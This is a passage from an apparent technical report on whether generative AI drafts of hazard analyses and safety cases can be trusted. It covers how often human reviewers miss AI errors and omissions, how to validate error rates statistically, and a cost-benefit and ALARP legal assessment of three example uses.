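The study tested whether people would notice a wrong answer, not a missing item, and the consultants worked with the model themselves instead of reviewing a finished draft. Even so, the result is uncomfortable for anyone who expects professionals to catch a model's mistakes, because the consultants with AI would have done better to ignore it.

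### Checking drafts in medicine and law

Most figures on professionals checking documents for errors come from medicine, partly because clinicians now sign notes that AI "scribes" write from recordings of consultations. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that two of the three commercial scribes they audited wrote notes of telephone consultations that included a physical examination. A clinician who remembers that the appointment was by phone can spot this error. Omissions are more common, making up 54% to 86% of all errors in three published audits of scribes.

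Fox and colleagues did not test human reviewers, but they collected results from studies that did. The table sets these beside Skitka's.

| Who checked | What they checked | Wrong statements caught | Missing items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with a cockpit aid | Gauges and a map | 35% | 59% |
| Students without the aid | The same | Does not apply | 97% |
| Physicians | Documents with planted errors | About a quarter to a third | About the same |
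| Two physicians | Clinical notes, some with wrong content | Classified 81% and 69% of notes correctly | No figure |
| Clinicians with the source beside them | Text with omissions | No figure | 50% |
| Twelve radiologists | Text with missing words | No figure | 42–92%, average 62% |

The physicians who looked for planted errors missed at least two-thirds of the omissions and at least two-thirds of the wrong statements. Since they were no worse at finding omissions, Fox and colleagues conclude that omissions are especially difficult for AI reviewers but not for reviewers in general. One study of one task is weak evidence for that conclusion, but it is still a reason not to assume that people reliably catch visible errors, as most arguments for expert review do.

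Clinicians with the source beside them found half of the omissions, which Fox and colleagues call an optimistic upper limit. This figure is the most relevant to use A, because someone moving an approved analysis into a new layout also has the source at hand. The argument that use A needs no tool qualification depends on the reviewer catching nearly every error. Reading the draft with the original open is not enough to support that argument, so the reviewer has to go through the original and find each value in the draft. The comparison is a little harsh, because a clinical note may properly leave out minor details, whereas a licence application may not leave out a temperature limit.

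The radiologists had an easier task than someone checking a hazard list for missing entries. A missing word often leaves a sentence that doesn't make sense, but a hazard list with a missing entry still reads normally.

Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. In one study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians agreed only fairly well on whether an automated reviewer's warnings were justified. In another, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4%. Some of the extra warnings may have been trivial or false, but an expert who reports few errors in a draft may also have missed some.

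People also miss errors in documents written by people. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers on AI. Human researchers examined all of them and confirmed 263, more than four per paper, and considered 86 of those more substantive. The medical results in the table show how much reviewers miss, but they include no comparison with reviewers of human-written drafts, so they don't show how much of this is due to AI.

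Lawyers face the same two problems, wrong content and missing content. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer can look up a fabricated citation, but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research the tool was supposed to do. A New York judge has described the neglect of binding appellate decisions as a major problem in AI-generated filings. The paper's point is argued rather than tested by experiment, but it describes use C well.

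Omissions are easier to notice when the reader knows what a document must contain. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), experts reviewed AI-written drafts of documents meant for drug regulators. They noticed that the drafts omitted the number of animals or samples in each group, the dosing schedule and the control group's results, which any study report should include. They also caught wrong numbers, such as an effect reported to begin after 11 hours instead of 7. Nobody had planted these errors, so we don't know how many others the experts missed. Of the drafts discussed in this section, these are the closest to use A, and the experts judged them unsuitable for submission because of the omissions.

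### How far this applies to safety engineers

These experiments tested students, pilots, consultants and clinicians. None tested safety engineers on drafts with planted errors. Viger's trial comes closest. Its eight practitioners clearly didn't approve every defeater they read, but the trial didn't include known errors for them to find.

Safety engineers have some advantages over the students in Skitka's study. A gauge in her simulator returned to normal after ten seconds, while an engineer may have days to read an analysis. Hazard analysis methods also train people to ask what could go wrong beyond what is written down. Since people monitor automation worst when they have other tasks, an engineer with protected time for the review should do better than a busy pilot. Many reviewers don't have protected time, though, and they are unlikely to get more of it if the tool was bought to shorten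 the schedule.

Other differences make the engineers' job harder. Every event that Skitka's students missed was visible on the screen, and the events were easy to notice, since the miss rate without the aid was only 3%. A hazard missing from use C's draft isn't displayed anywhere. The engineer also gets no feedback for years, if ever, and may already have read dozens of good drafts. Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, argue that people tend to look for an acceptable answer instead of the best one, and so are likely to accept AI output that contains no obvious errors. A draft that omits some hazards contains no obvious errors if the hazards it does list are genuine. On balance, the published detection rates probably underestimate what engineers would catch in use A with a careful comparison, and overestimate how many omissions they would catch in use C.

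A company could measure how well its own reviewers catch errors by copying the design Wickens, Clegg and colleagues used in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. They let the automation work correctly many times and then made it fail, either by giving wrong advice or by giving none. In a safety department, reviewers would check several sound drafts before receiving one that rates a hazard too low or omits a hazard, and the company would count how often they miss each kind of error.

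Omissions are hard to plant. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A hazard deleted from a list may also survive in a requirement or a test, where an alert reviewer could find it. That would make a review exercise with planted omissions easier than real use, where a hazard that was never listed leaves no trace in later documents.

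### Countermeasures and what they cost

Every countermeasure takes up some of the time the draft saved, and that saving may be small. Clinicians at NYU answered patients' messages only 7% faster with AI drafts, or about 20 seconds per message, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. The researchers warned that reviewing and editing could offset the gain.

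In Skitka's experiment, briefing students on automation bias cut the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third. A briefing takes one short session per reviewer and is worth doing for any use. The briefing in the experiment did not reduce missed events, so it can't justify use C. Telling people to verify the output, as most company policies do, had no reliable effect.

If engineers write their own answer before seeing the AI's draft, the draft can't influence their search. For a hazard list, though, they have to do the whole analysis themselves, so this saves no time. The AI may also add little afterwards, as it did for the radiologists in the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues.

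Requiring reviewers to write a reason for each entry they accept takes less time than a full analysis and should reduce careless approval of wrong ratings. But it probably would not reveal missing entries, because reviewers give reasons only for the entries they see. Sarkar and colleagues suggest having the AI criticise its own suggestions by pointing out risks and alternatives beside each one. They describe a prototype for spreadsheets but leave open when the criticism should appear and in what form.

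**Adding AI reviewers.** For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, Paul Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. Each added system gives the reviewer more warnings to read, and Litvak did not measure how many were false. The checker in *To Err Is Human* caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and about one in six of its warnings was false. These rates make AI useful as a second reader after a person's own review, but they don't support replacing the person, particularly for finding omissions.

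**Listing the facts first** is the only measured countermeasure that improves the detection of omissions, but Fox and colleagues tested it on AI reviewers, not people. They asked a model to score clinical notes for accuracy and completeness. It flagged 59% of the notes with wrong content but only 5% of those with an omission, about the same as the 6% of flawless notes it flagged. The best of their eight designs flagged 8% of the notes with an omission. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, flagged 91% of the notes with wrong content and 20% of those with an omission.

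They then had the model list every fact established in the consultation and check the note for each one, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. One version of this method caught 25% of omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of flawless notes. Another caught 37%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Both still missed most omissions, and neither worked when the omitted fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

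People can use the same method, and in use A the approved analysis already contains the list of values to check. An engineer or a simple program extracts every value, and the reviewer ticks each one off in the new document. At 20 seconds each, 300 values would take less than two hours. Human reviewers would probably do much better than the models did, because finding a number is easier than judging whether a paragraph conveys a symptom.

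In use C, nobody has a complete list of hazards, but the team can list what it has considered. For the lane-centring function, a reviewer could require an entry for each of the 168 combinations of function and HAZOP prompt. This would expose skipped functions but might not reveal the case in which nobody is steering, which the human analysts' HAZOP didn't list separately either.

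## Whether a use-case score can be validated

When a company rates a use of AI as low risk, it is predicting that serious errors in future documents will rarely get past reviewers. A prediction about safety arguments is much harder to test than a brake, which engineers can apply ten thousand times on a rig.

Software engineers define reliability as the probability that software runs without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to language models, counting future tasks instead of time. "Low risk" for use A might then mean a 95% chance that the next 50 converted chapters contain no serious copying error. To test that claim, a company must be able to recognise errors and needs a large sample of tasks that resemble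 its own.

### No answer key

Programmers can benchmark coding tools because a program passes or fails its tests. But nobody can confirm before deployment that a hazard list is complete, and competent engineers will draw different fault trees for the same system. Siddique adds that even a correctly identified hazard has no fixed severity. If a humanoid robot moves its arm unexpectedly, the severity is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not react to a warning. A test that accepts only "high" would be wrong in two of these three settings.

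Errors in the output have the same problem. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue that omitting a basic cause from a fault tree may be better or worse than combining two causes with the wrong logic, depending on where in the system the error falls. Their main example is a hospital's risk assessment before surgery. The high oxygen levels of a routine anaesthetic can cause fatal lung damage in patients who have had the chemotherapy drug bleomycin, even years earlier. A summary that omits an old prescription is usually harmless, but omitting this one could kill the patient. A score that counts omissions would treat the two alike.

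Clegg and colleagues also point out that experienced staff have mostly done the critical tasks, so there may be little or no data on the errors people make in them. A company may therefore have no baseline for showing that its tool is no worse than its engineers.

Rating known hazards is the task that comes closest to having an answer key, because Wu and colleagues built one. Certified engineers wrote the original ratings in project workshops. Two more engineers then reviewed each case separately and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. GPT-5.5 matched the final class in 41.5% of cases, which is too low to be explained by disagreement between experts. But if a model matched 92% of the ratings, this test couldn't distinguish its remaining errors from reasonable differences of opinion. The reviewers would probably have agreed less than 90% of the time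 if they had rated the cases from scratch instead of starting from the same existing ratings.

All 3,000 of those cases also concern unintended drive force. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose a single malfunction to see how models handle the same fault in different situations, and they acknowledge that this leaves out most automotive hazards. A team working on a lane-centring function would learn very little from a good score on this test about how the model rates steering faults.

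An accident would reveal an escaped error too late to be useful as a test. Suppose a missed hazard causes an accident in one year out of 20 on average. The chance of three years without an accident is then 86%, even though the hazard is present throughout. Siddique notes that companies usually keep incident databases private because of liability and commercial secrecy, so other companies can't learn from those accidents.

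### Quizzes and published examples

Researchers have therefore tested things that are easier to mark. Of the eight works in Graydon and Lehman's review that included any test, four quizzed the model on its knowledge and six checked whether it could reproduce something a person had written.

One group asked 13 knowledge questions and six that required the model to produce a small example. A typical question was how many kinds of element a goal structure, a common diagram of a safety argument, contains. Knowing the notation, which anyone can look up, doesn't show that a model can argue that a system is safe. Graydon and Lehman show a Google AI overview for a search about safety cases for "PES", which presumably meant programmable electronic systems. The overview correctly explained that a safety case has claims, evidence and arguments, but then discussed masks, gloves and full body suits. A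 model that made this mistake could still answer questions about notation correctly.

In one test on published examples, researchers asked a model for defeaters to 58 propositions from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Human assessors marked each result as a complete match, a partial match or no match with the defeaters people had written, and the model fully identified more than half. Such examples are older than the models' training cut-off, so the models may have been recalling them. The marking scheme also treats the human list as complete, so a valid defeater missing from it earns no credit. Other researchers reported that a model hadn't produced the "right number" of defeaters, and Graydon and Lehman reasonably ask what the right number is.

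Graydon and Lehman also list aviation standards that require a great deal of work missing from these small examples. A model can do well on a one-page argument and fail on a real one, where the evidence for a claim may be in a document cited 300 pages later.

A company can avoid the recall problem by testing on its own unpublished analyses. Bloomfield suggests collecting a shared set of evaluation cases from the literature, from practice, and from AI-generated examples. The AI-generated cases would be new to the model, but they would contain only the kinds of flaw that an AI generated, so they would be a poor test of whether a model misses the same flaws as other models.

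Automatic marking has a similar weakness. One widely used measure, BLEU, scores how closely a text matches a reference text word for word, and another, cosine similarity, compares numerical representations of the words. Clegg and colleagues point out that neither measures meaning or detects missing information. They say the only way to check for omissions is still to compare the output with the source by hand. This comparison is possible for use A but not for use C.

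They propose a partial remedy for tasks that AI evaluators mark, in which several evaluators would apply a mix of weighted measures and a person would review any output the evaluators disagree on. This should catch many wrong statements, but if all the evaluators overlook the same omission, they will agree and nobody will review the output.

General benchmarks of language models are even further from assurance work. A SAFECOMP 2025 position paper is titled *One-Size-Fits-All Evaluation of LLMs for Safety Assurance Considered Harmful*, and Clegg and colleagues write that generic benchmarks "carry no weight" in most safety-critical settings. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues explain part of the reason. Software's reliability depends on its operational profile, the mix of inputs its users actually give it. Suppose a tool converts 99% of tables correctly but only 80% of paragraphs that contain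 conditions such as "unless the second pump is running". It scores 97% on a benchmark of nine-tenths tables and one-tenth conditional paragraphs, but gets 88% right at a company whose analyses are 40% tables and 60% conditional paragraphs. A score predicts the company's results only if it reflects the company's own mix of work.

### Three thousand clean outputs

A company with a realistic test and a reliable way to mark it still has to decide how many outputs to check. If a tool makes a serious error in a share p of its outputs, the chance that n outputs in a row contain no serious errors is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, the company needs a run without a serious error that is long enough that a tool with exactly that rate would produce it less than 5% of the time. The smallest n that satisfies 0.999^n < 0.05 is 2,995. Dividing 3 by the error rate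 gives a good approximation.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Outputs needed if none has a serious error | Outputs needed if one does |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 10 have a serious error | 29 | 46 |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

If each output is a whole safety case, no company could check enough of them. Yu and colleagues report that writing and maintaining a large safety case can take several months. A company that finished ten a year would need about 300 years to reach 2,995.

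Use A looks more promising if each copied value counts as one output, since ten chapters of 300 values each would supply 3,000. But the values in a chapter share a source, a prompt and a layout, so one misread column heading can corrupt 40 of them at once. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of values in a chapter and ρ measures how strongly errors in the same chapter are correlated. If ρ is only 0.01, the 3,000 values count as about 750 independent ones, enough to support a claim of 1 in 250. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues mention an Anthropic report that recommends a correction of this kind for related test items. Their own method assumes that every task starts in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones, so it doesn't cover a tool that remembers past projects.

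The calculation also assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they notice only half, as clinicians did when checking for omissions even with the source beside them, the company needs about 6,000 clean outputs. Nobody knows what share of omissions from a hazard list the checkers notice, so no number of clean outputs would support the claim.

The strength of a 0% result also depends on the size of the test. Clegg and colleagues cite a hospital system that cut invented advice about contrast dosing from 8% to 0% by looking up local documents before answering. If a test of 100 cases finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. A 3% rate would be a big improvement on 8%, but a poor basis for a "low risk" rating if the errors can kill.

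Past experience with similar tasks can reduce the number of outputs a company has to check, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues provide a formal way to include it. Suppose a tool has converted 40 chapters without a serious error. If the company initially considered every error rate equally likely, the chance that the next 40 are also clean is 41 in 81, or 51%. If it treats its earlier experience as equivalent to 200 more clean chapters, the chance rises to 86%. Two managers could therefore reach very different scores from the same 40 chapters. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate the result for a range of starting assumptions and report the range of results. A company that did the same here would report 51–86%, which is more informative than "low risk".

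Showing that a tool is bad takes far fewer outputs than showing that it is good. The models Wu and colleagues tested wrongly rated about 15% of the serious hazards as QM. At that rate, a sample of 20 outputs would contain at least one such error 96% of the time. A company could rule out a weak tool in an afternoon, and should do so before planning a longer trial.

### Splitting the claim with planted errors

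A serious error escapes only if the tool makes it and the reviewers miss it, and the company can test these separately. If 299 outputs contain no serious error, the tool's error rate is probably below 1 in 100. If reviewers then catch all 29 errors planted in other drafts, they probably miss fewer than 1 in 10. Multiplying the two rates gives fewer than 1 escaped error per 1,000 outputs, from about 330 checks instead of 3,000. Confidence in the combined result is at least 90%, rather than the 95% for each test, because either estimate could be wrong.

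This is the most practical way to support a low score for use A, but it works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. They are probably easier to spot, because the tool's own errors tend to read well. If reviewers catch nearly every planted error but only half of the real ones, the escape rate could be as high as 1 in 200. The company can reduce this problem by planting errors that the tool made earlier and that a slower, more thorough check found. The 299 outputs need the same thorough check, since the usual review would miss some of the errors the company is trying to count.

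A small trial also gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 27 of 30 planted errors, their true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. People also read more carefully when they know they are in a trial. To reduce this effect, a company can occasionally plant errors in ordinary work, with the reviewers' general consent, as long as it records each one and removes it before the document goes any further.

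For use C, engineers can test reviewers by deleting a hazard from a list, but they can only delete hazards they already know about. A trial might show that reviewers notice when "steers too little" is missing, because everyone expects it on the list. It would not estimate how often they notice the absence of a hazard that nobody in the company has thought of.

### Running an unaided team in parallel

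Graydon and Lehman want the tools compared with the relevant alternatives. The direct way to do this is to have two teams analyse the same system, one with the tool and one without. Engineers who don't know which team wrote which analysis then judge every entry and combine the valid ones into a single list. Like any list of hazards, it will be incomplete, but it is the best available standard for judging both teams.

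One comparison is weak evidence, because two unaided teams would also produce different lists. The company could repeat the exercise on eight projects, with the teams taking turns to use the tool. If the tool made no difference, the aided team would do better in seven or more of the eight about 3.5% of the time, so seven wins would be good evidence that it helps. Eight projects could take years, but shorter exercises on parts of a system would be faster.

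Parallel running doubles the cost of the analysis during the trial, but the combined list should be better than either team's own. It is also the only one of these tests that directly compares the tool with what the company would otherwise do. Adding a third team with a good checklist would show whether a cheaper aid does as well.

A trial of this size can't detect rare errors, and it can't reveal hazards that both teams missed. Engineers will also probably search more carefully during the trial, when they know another team is analysing the same system, than a year later, when there is no other team and the schedule is shorter.

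### Estimating what everyone missed

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many items are on neither. It is used to estimate fish populations, and Bloomfield tried it on defeaters. Parallel running produces the two lists, so a company can calculate an estimate at almost no extra cost.

The result depends on what counts as the same item. One item from ChatGPT was that over-abstraction in model checking, a method of automatic proof, may conceal real defects. One from Gemini was that a particular model in the project leaves out timing and hardware failures. Bloomfield treated the second as a specific instance of the first. If two lists of 40 share 23 items, the estimated total is 70, but it rises to 89 if a stricter reader rejects five of the matches. Bloomfield also left out security defeaters and those about the assurance case itself before he calculated, and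 a different choice would have changed his totals.

He notes that common training data makes the two models' lists less independent, which biases the estimate dangerously low. Suppose a system has 100 real defeaters. Sixty are of a kind that appears often in published work, and each model finds 90% of these. The other 40 are specific to the system, and each model finds 10%. Each model then lists 58 defeaters, and the two lists share about 49. The formula estimates a total of about 69, and the models have found 67 between them, so the search looks almost finished. But 33 defeaters are still missing, nearly all of them specific to the system.

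Suppose an engineer who knows the system replaces one of the models, and finds 70% of the common defeaters and half of the specific ones. The engineer lists 62 defeaters and shares about 40 with the remaining model, so the two have found 80 between them. The estimated total rises to about 90, which is much closer to the true number but still too low. A company that sees a gap of ten between the estimate and the number found will keep looking.

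The method can also overestimate how many defeaters are still missing. Invented defeaters on one list have no match on the other, which raises the estimate, so engineers have to remove invalid entries first. Dividing the system between two teams also raises the estimate, because their lists will share few items even if they have found nearly everything.

A high estimate from two clean lists is a good reason to continue the search, but a low one isn't a good reason to stop, especially if language models produced both lists. The estimate also gives every defeater equal weight, so it doesn't show whether the missing ones are trivial or fatal.

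### Logs and retesting

After approval, the company can log every error that the reviewers missed and a test engineer, assessor or regulator found later. The number of entries is a minimum for how many errors got past review. An empty log is weaker evidence, because the later checks may have missed the same errors.

A log is useful only if it records what produced each output. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists several ways a hazard analysis tool could fail to do this. The tool might not log one of its calls to the model, or might attribute two parts of an analysis to different model versions without warning. The written principles that guide the model might change between runs. The tool might also email a report before validation errors are resolved. A company that later finds a serious error won't know which other documents to recheck if it can't tell which version produced the error.

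A new model version invalidates part of the earlier evidence, and a new prompt can too. In the test by Wu and colleagues, changing only the prompt nearly tripled the most dangerous rating error. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, written principles specific to the tool raised its average safety score by about 80% on a set of adversarial tests, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no effect. The company should therefore retest whenever the model, prompt, principles or document collection changes.

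For a retest, the company can run the old and new versions on the same private cases and have engineers examine every case where the results differ. With 60 cases this takes days instead of months, and it will usually show if the new version is much worse at something the old one did well. This comparison can't support a low score by itself, because even 60 cases without an error show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 20. The test also gets easier if the team adjusts its prompts until the cases come out right, so the company should keep some cases that the team has never seen.

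A supplier's release schedule can make a good trial of little use. Suppose a company needs three months to check 299 outputs, and its supplier replaces the model every four months. The company has a valid score for only one month in four. It can avoid this by running a frozen copy of a model on its own computers, but it will then have an older model than its competitors use, and it will have to repeat the whole trial when it upgrades.

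## Weighing hours saved against errors missed: a worked assessment

A company that can't measure how many errors its reviewers miss can still calculate the highest cost per missed error at which a tool would pay for itself. For some uses, that figure is so low or so high that the company can decide whether to use the tool without a precise error rate.

### The calculation

The calculation has two halves:

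> **Net saving** = (drafting hours saved − extra checking hours − correction hours − upkeep hours) × cost of an hour
>
> **Net harm** = (errors that escape with the tool − errors that escape without it) × average cost of an escaped error

Generative AI is worth using if the net saving is larger than the net harm. Upkeep reduces the saving, and covers licences, writing instructions, and retesting whenever the supplier changes the model. False doubts also reduce the saving, because engineers spend hours dismissing them. False confidence and omissions count as harm.

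The average cost of an escaped error is the chance that it leads to an accident multiplied by what the accident would cost, plus the cost of fixing the error if somebody finds it first. This average can mislead, because one fatal hazard may account for nearly all of it. Net harm can also be negative if the tool finds flaws that people miss, so that fewer errors escape. The tool may then be worth paying for even when it saves no time.

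### Where drafting sped up and review did not

The best evidence on how much work checking takes comes from software companies, which log every change to their code and every review of it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief in June 2025 had set a target of doubling output per engineer within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the product. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2.

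The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved twice as many without comment. Automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

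So the company provided staff time for only part of the extra checking, and the checking became less thorough. Less thorough checking reduces the hours recorded in the first half of the formula but raises the risk of missed errors in the second, and those errors may not come to light for years. A manager who looks only at hours will see a larger saving.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. For example, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. This counts in the tool's favour, although they caution that such measures miss defects and incidents. An assurance department has no equivalent measure, because it does not reverse a hazard list a week after approving it.

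Spending on one of the tools also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, while each developer's pull requests rose only about 1.7 times. At $100 an hour, $856 equals about eight and a half hours of work. The company set no spending limits on its tools, which He and colleagues consider unusually favourable conditions. Their conservative estimate is that AI itself contributed a 1.46-fold increase, not a doubling. The gain was 44% in newer code and 12% in older code, and the 12% could have been due to chance. Engineers who mostly modify old plants may also gain less than a demonstration on a new design suggests.

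Faster drafting doesn't always produce more finished work either. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined more than 100,000 developers and found that the newest AI agents brought the cumulative increase in saved code changes to 180%. According to MIT Sloan, developers with AI started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that people still do. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. That is close to zero, where the two would work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. Four app marketplaces had somewhat more new apps, but total app use didn't rise. An assurance department should therefore count accepted analyses rather than drafts.

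A second tool that reviews the first one's drafts may not relieve the reviewers. Developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) blamed the extra review burden on the quality, number and size of AI-assisted changes, on pressure to produce, and on authors who took too little care with their submissions. Those whose teams used AI for reviewing didn't report less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and teams with the worst backlogs may be the first to buy such tools.

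Nobody seems to have published measurements like these for safety engineering. The Department of Energy's nuclear demonstration comes closest, but its reported saving leaves out the expert's checking time. A company will have to time its own first few analyses, recording drafting, checking, correction and upkeep separately.

### Uses A, B and C in figures

The hours, prices and error counts below are invented unless the text names their source. An engineer's hour costs £100 throughout.

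| | Use A: one chapter in a new layout | Use B: defeaters in one safety case | Use C: one hazard list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting hours saved | 120 | 0 | 110 |
| Extra checking hours | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Correction hours | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Upkeep hours | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Net hours | 60 saved | 50 spent | 50 saved |
| Net saving | £6,000 | −£5,000 | £5,000 |
| Input that decides the case | Quality of the comparison, and number of chapters | Serious flaws that reviewers would have missed | Change in the number of hazards missed |

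In use A, suppose the tool makes five copying errors in a chapter and a full comparison with the original catches 95% of them, leaving 0.25 errors per chapter. If engineers copying by hand leave the same number, the tool adds no harm and the company keeps the whole £6,000. If reviewers catch only half, as clinicians did when looking for omissions with the source beside them, 2.5 errors get through. Use A then saves money overall only if an escaped error costs less than about £2,700.

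Checking one page in ten would save another 27 hours, or £2,700, but about 4.5 of the five errors would get through. The shortcut would be justified only if each additional error cost less than about £635. A single query from the regulator about a wrong number could cost more than that in engineers' time.

The 20 upkeep hours per chapter are based on the assumption that the company spends 300 hours writing instructions and testing the tool, then converts 15 chapters. Each chapter saves 80 hours before upkeep, so the company breaks even during the fourth. If it had only one chapter to convert, it would lose 220 hours.

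Use B costs £5,000. Engineers read 90 proposed defeaters at ten minutes each, then spend an hour on each of the 30 that seem worth pursuing, roughly the proportion that practitioners adopted in Viger's trial. The money is well spent if the search finds one error that would otherwise have escaped and cost more than £5,000. If it finds such an error in only one safety case out of five, the error has to cost more than £25,000. A serious flaw in a reactor's safety case could easily cost that much, but a wrong cross-reference probably wouldn't. The company therefore needs to know how serious the additional defeaters are, and Viger's figures give only their number.

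For use C, suppose the system has 100 hazards. If Siddique's unmeasured figures are right, an engineer alone finds 85 and an engineer reviewing an AI draft finds 68, so the engineer using the tool misses 17 more. The £5,000 saved is about £294 for each of those 17, or under three hours of an engineer's time. The tool saves money overall only if the extra missed hazards cost less than that on average. Adding a forgotten requirement and its test would usually cost more, even if somebody noticed the omission before the system went into service.

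If the tool leaves only one more hazard off the list, the break-even cost of a missed hazard is £5,000, and the decision is much closer. If it leaves off one fewer, as Siddique's formula allows when a draft barely distracts the reviewer, using it saves money whatever a missed hazard costs. Changes in the hours saved have much less effect. Doubling the saving to 100 hours raises the first break-even cost only to £588. A company considering use C should therefore spend its trial budget on measuring how many hazards its reviewers miss rather than on timing the drafts more precisely.

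### Whether the law allows the trade

A use of generative AI may be unlawful even if the hours it saves outweigh the errors it misses. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks to their staff and to everyone else "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually say that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The usual test comes from a 1949 court case against the National Coal Board, quoted in guidance from NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore energy regulator. The judge weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avoid it. An employer may leave out a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

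Nuclear inspectors work from the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, last revised in October 2025. They ask what more an operator could do to reduce a risk and why the operator shouldn't do it. No law specifies how far costs must exceed benefits to be grossly disproportionate. A former head of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, once suggested that costs could reach three times the benefit for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about twice the benefit where the risk is low and about ten times where it is higher.

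In use C, the safety measure is the engineer's own search for hazards, and the sacrifice is the £5,000 that the company gives up by keeping it. The disproportion factor lowers the break-even cost of a missed hazard:

| Extra hazards missed out of 100 | No factor | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | £294 | £147 | £29 |
| 1 | £5,000 | £2,500 | £500 |

The assessment also needs a monetary value for a death. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors that the regulator has since withdrawn, used about £1 million. At that value, £5,000 is equivalent to a 1 in 200 chance that the missed hazard kills somebody. Without the factor, a company could accept nearly that much risk to save 50 hours of work and still show a net benefit on paper. A factor of ten lowers that limit to 1 in 2,000. A higher value would lower it further, and ONRSR's *Meaning of duty to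 ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021), from Australia's rail safety regulator, cites 5 million Australian dollars.

ONR doesn't accept a favourable cost-benefit analysis as the only argument. It also doesn't accept one as a reason to reject established good practice unless the alternative is demonstrably as good or better, and it disregards whether the operator can afford the measure.

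Safety engineers use "reverse ALARP" to mean arguing that an existing safeguard costs too much to keep. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) gives the example of an owner who argues that repairing a broken safeguard is no longer worth the money because the installation is near the end of its life. The guidance rejects such arguments because, if the safeguard was worth installing, it is good practice to repair it. Oil & Gas UK is an industry body, but regulators have taken a similar line. ONR doesn't use the term, but it doesn't usually accept less protection than current good practice provides. HSE's withdrawn guidance told inspectors that the law ruled out accepting "a less protected but significantly cheaper option" and that relaxing controls would be exceptional. HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but says it doesn't intend to change the principles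 of its framework for tolerable risk.

ONRSR is slightly more permissive. After a thorough risk assessment, a rail operator may remove a control in limited circumstances, for example if maintaining it has become much more expensive, if newer controls now do most of what it did, or if it was never necessary. Removing a control to cut operating costs, without considering whether keeping it is reasonably practicable, is not acceptable.

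These rules mostly concern physical safeguards and operating procedures. They probably also cover an engineer's search for hazards, though no court seems to have considered the question. ONR says that methods of risk analysis can count as good practice, and Oil & Gas UK warns that failing to identify a hazard can undermine every decision that follows. A company that replaced its engineers' own search with the review of an AI draft, solely to save £5,000, would come very close to making a reverse argument. It could answer that the new method finds at least as many hazards, but it would have to demonstrate this.

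The same rule supports use B. At a factor of ten, the £5,000 search is grossly disproportionate only if it removes less than £500 worth of risk, so an operator could struggle to justify skipping it. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE expected operators to adopt new technology unless they could clearly show gross disproportion.

Once a company uses the model's search alongside its reviewers' own, cancelling either one gives up a safeguard. Suppose the reviewers' search takes 80 hours and a manager proposes cancelling it to save £8,000. The company would lose the 23 in every 100 defeaters that only people found in Viger's trial, even though the model found slightly more overall than people did. At 100 defeaters per safety case, cancelling saves money only if each lost defeater costs less than about £348 on average, before applying any disproportion factor. In use A, by contrast, a company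 might replace a person's comparison with a program that checks every copied value, because the program would do the same check.

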